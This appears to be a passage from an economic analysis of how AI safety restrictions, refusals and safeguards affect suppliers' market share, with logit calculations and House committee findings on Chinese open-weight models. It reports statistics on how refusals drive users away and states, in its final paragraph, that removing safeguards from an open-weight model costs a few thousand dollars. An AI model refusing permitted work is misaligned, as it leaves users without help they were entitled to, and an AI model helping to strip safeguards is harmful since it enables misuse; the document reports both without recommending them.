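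Greater intelligence produced 61% of this gain, or $23 to $32, and better tone, formatting and readability produced some of the rest. At that pace, a penalty worth $11.20 would cancel four to six months of progress in intelligence. The comparison is crude because it values one company's lead the same as progress across the whole market.

Leads of that length are hard to keep. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution estimated in July that the best Chinese models were six to nine months behind the American ones. By September the gap in hacking ability was smaller. The House committees cite an American developer's finding that a Chinese open-weight model was about as good at building cyberattacks as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release. A lead also matters little for routine work that older models already do well.

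Narrow restrictions reduce the average penalty, and each refusal may also discourage fewer users as a company refines its rules. Kireyev estimated that a refusal by the March 2023 version of GPT-4 lowered the chance that the user would send another message by 17.4 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the November 2023 version and 9.8 points for the January 2024 version. The smaller drops in later versions could also reflect changes in who used each version or what they asked.

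Even rare failures can matter to the users who encounter them. Kireyev cites an earlier study of a banking chatbot in which about 45% of long-term departures followed a single failed exchange, though some of those customers may have been about to leave anyway. The specialists affected by a narrow rule, such as the biologists who used Fable 5, may also be the customers willing to pay the most.

A safeguard also affects market share only if users know it exists. About 60% of Zou's respondents did not know assistants' training policies. If a promise worth $11.20 were as little known, the private assistant's share would fall from 61% to about 54% (0.4 × 61 + 0.6 × 50), or to 53% if a third of users never reconsider.

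Business customers may also not know which AI model is inside a product, just as Cursor's users could not see which model was inside Composer 2. The House committees propose a list of the AI models in each product, which would let a supplier with a trusted model get credit for it.

Making a safeguard more visible doesn't help when buyers know the facts and choose the cheaper product anyway, as Airbnb and DoorDash did. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, expects companies to "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost" (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). A safeguard that protects strangers is even harder to sell, because making it more visible only shows users what they are giving up for other people.

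Free trials and default placement can help a stricter product, as they helped Bing. Suppose the default assistant has 80% of a market and adds a rule that makes it worth $10 a month less to its users. In a logit model with a weight of 0.04 per dollar, its share falls to 73% if all users reconsider their choice and to 75% if a third of them never do.

Defaults have less effect when people have to use a product actively. Google puts Gemini in front of many people, but only 17% of Gemini's monthly mobile users opened it on a given day in December 2025, compared with 43.5% for ChatGPT, according to Cohen and colleagues.

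Businesses used to be slow to switch AI suppliers. In a Menlo survey described by BigDATAwire, only 11% of teams had changed supplier in the year to mid-2025. But DoorDash told the House committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, although one would take six months. Software that makes Chinese models easy to replace would do the same for American ones.

A rule that binds every supplier removes the competitive disadvantage. If all products lose the same amount of value, every term in the logit formula shrinks by the same factor, so market shares don't change. The House committees' proposal to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and critical infrastructure would have a similar effect for some buyers, although it restricts models by country of origin rather than safety.

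Common rules can also strengthen the largest companies, as Kireyev and Vitorino found for moderation. Such rules are hard to enforce on models that anyone can download, because a company can rename a copy, adapt it and build it into another product. According to the House committees, removing the safeguards from a powerful Chinese open-weight model costs a few thousand dollars in computing power. People who want an unrestricted model would still have one, and a common rule would mainly equalise competition among the suppliers who obey it.
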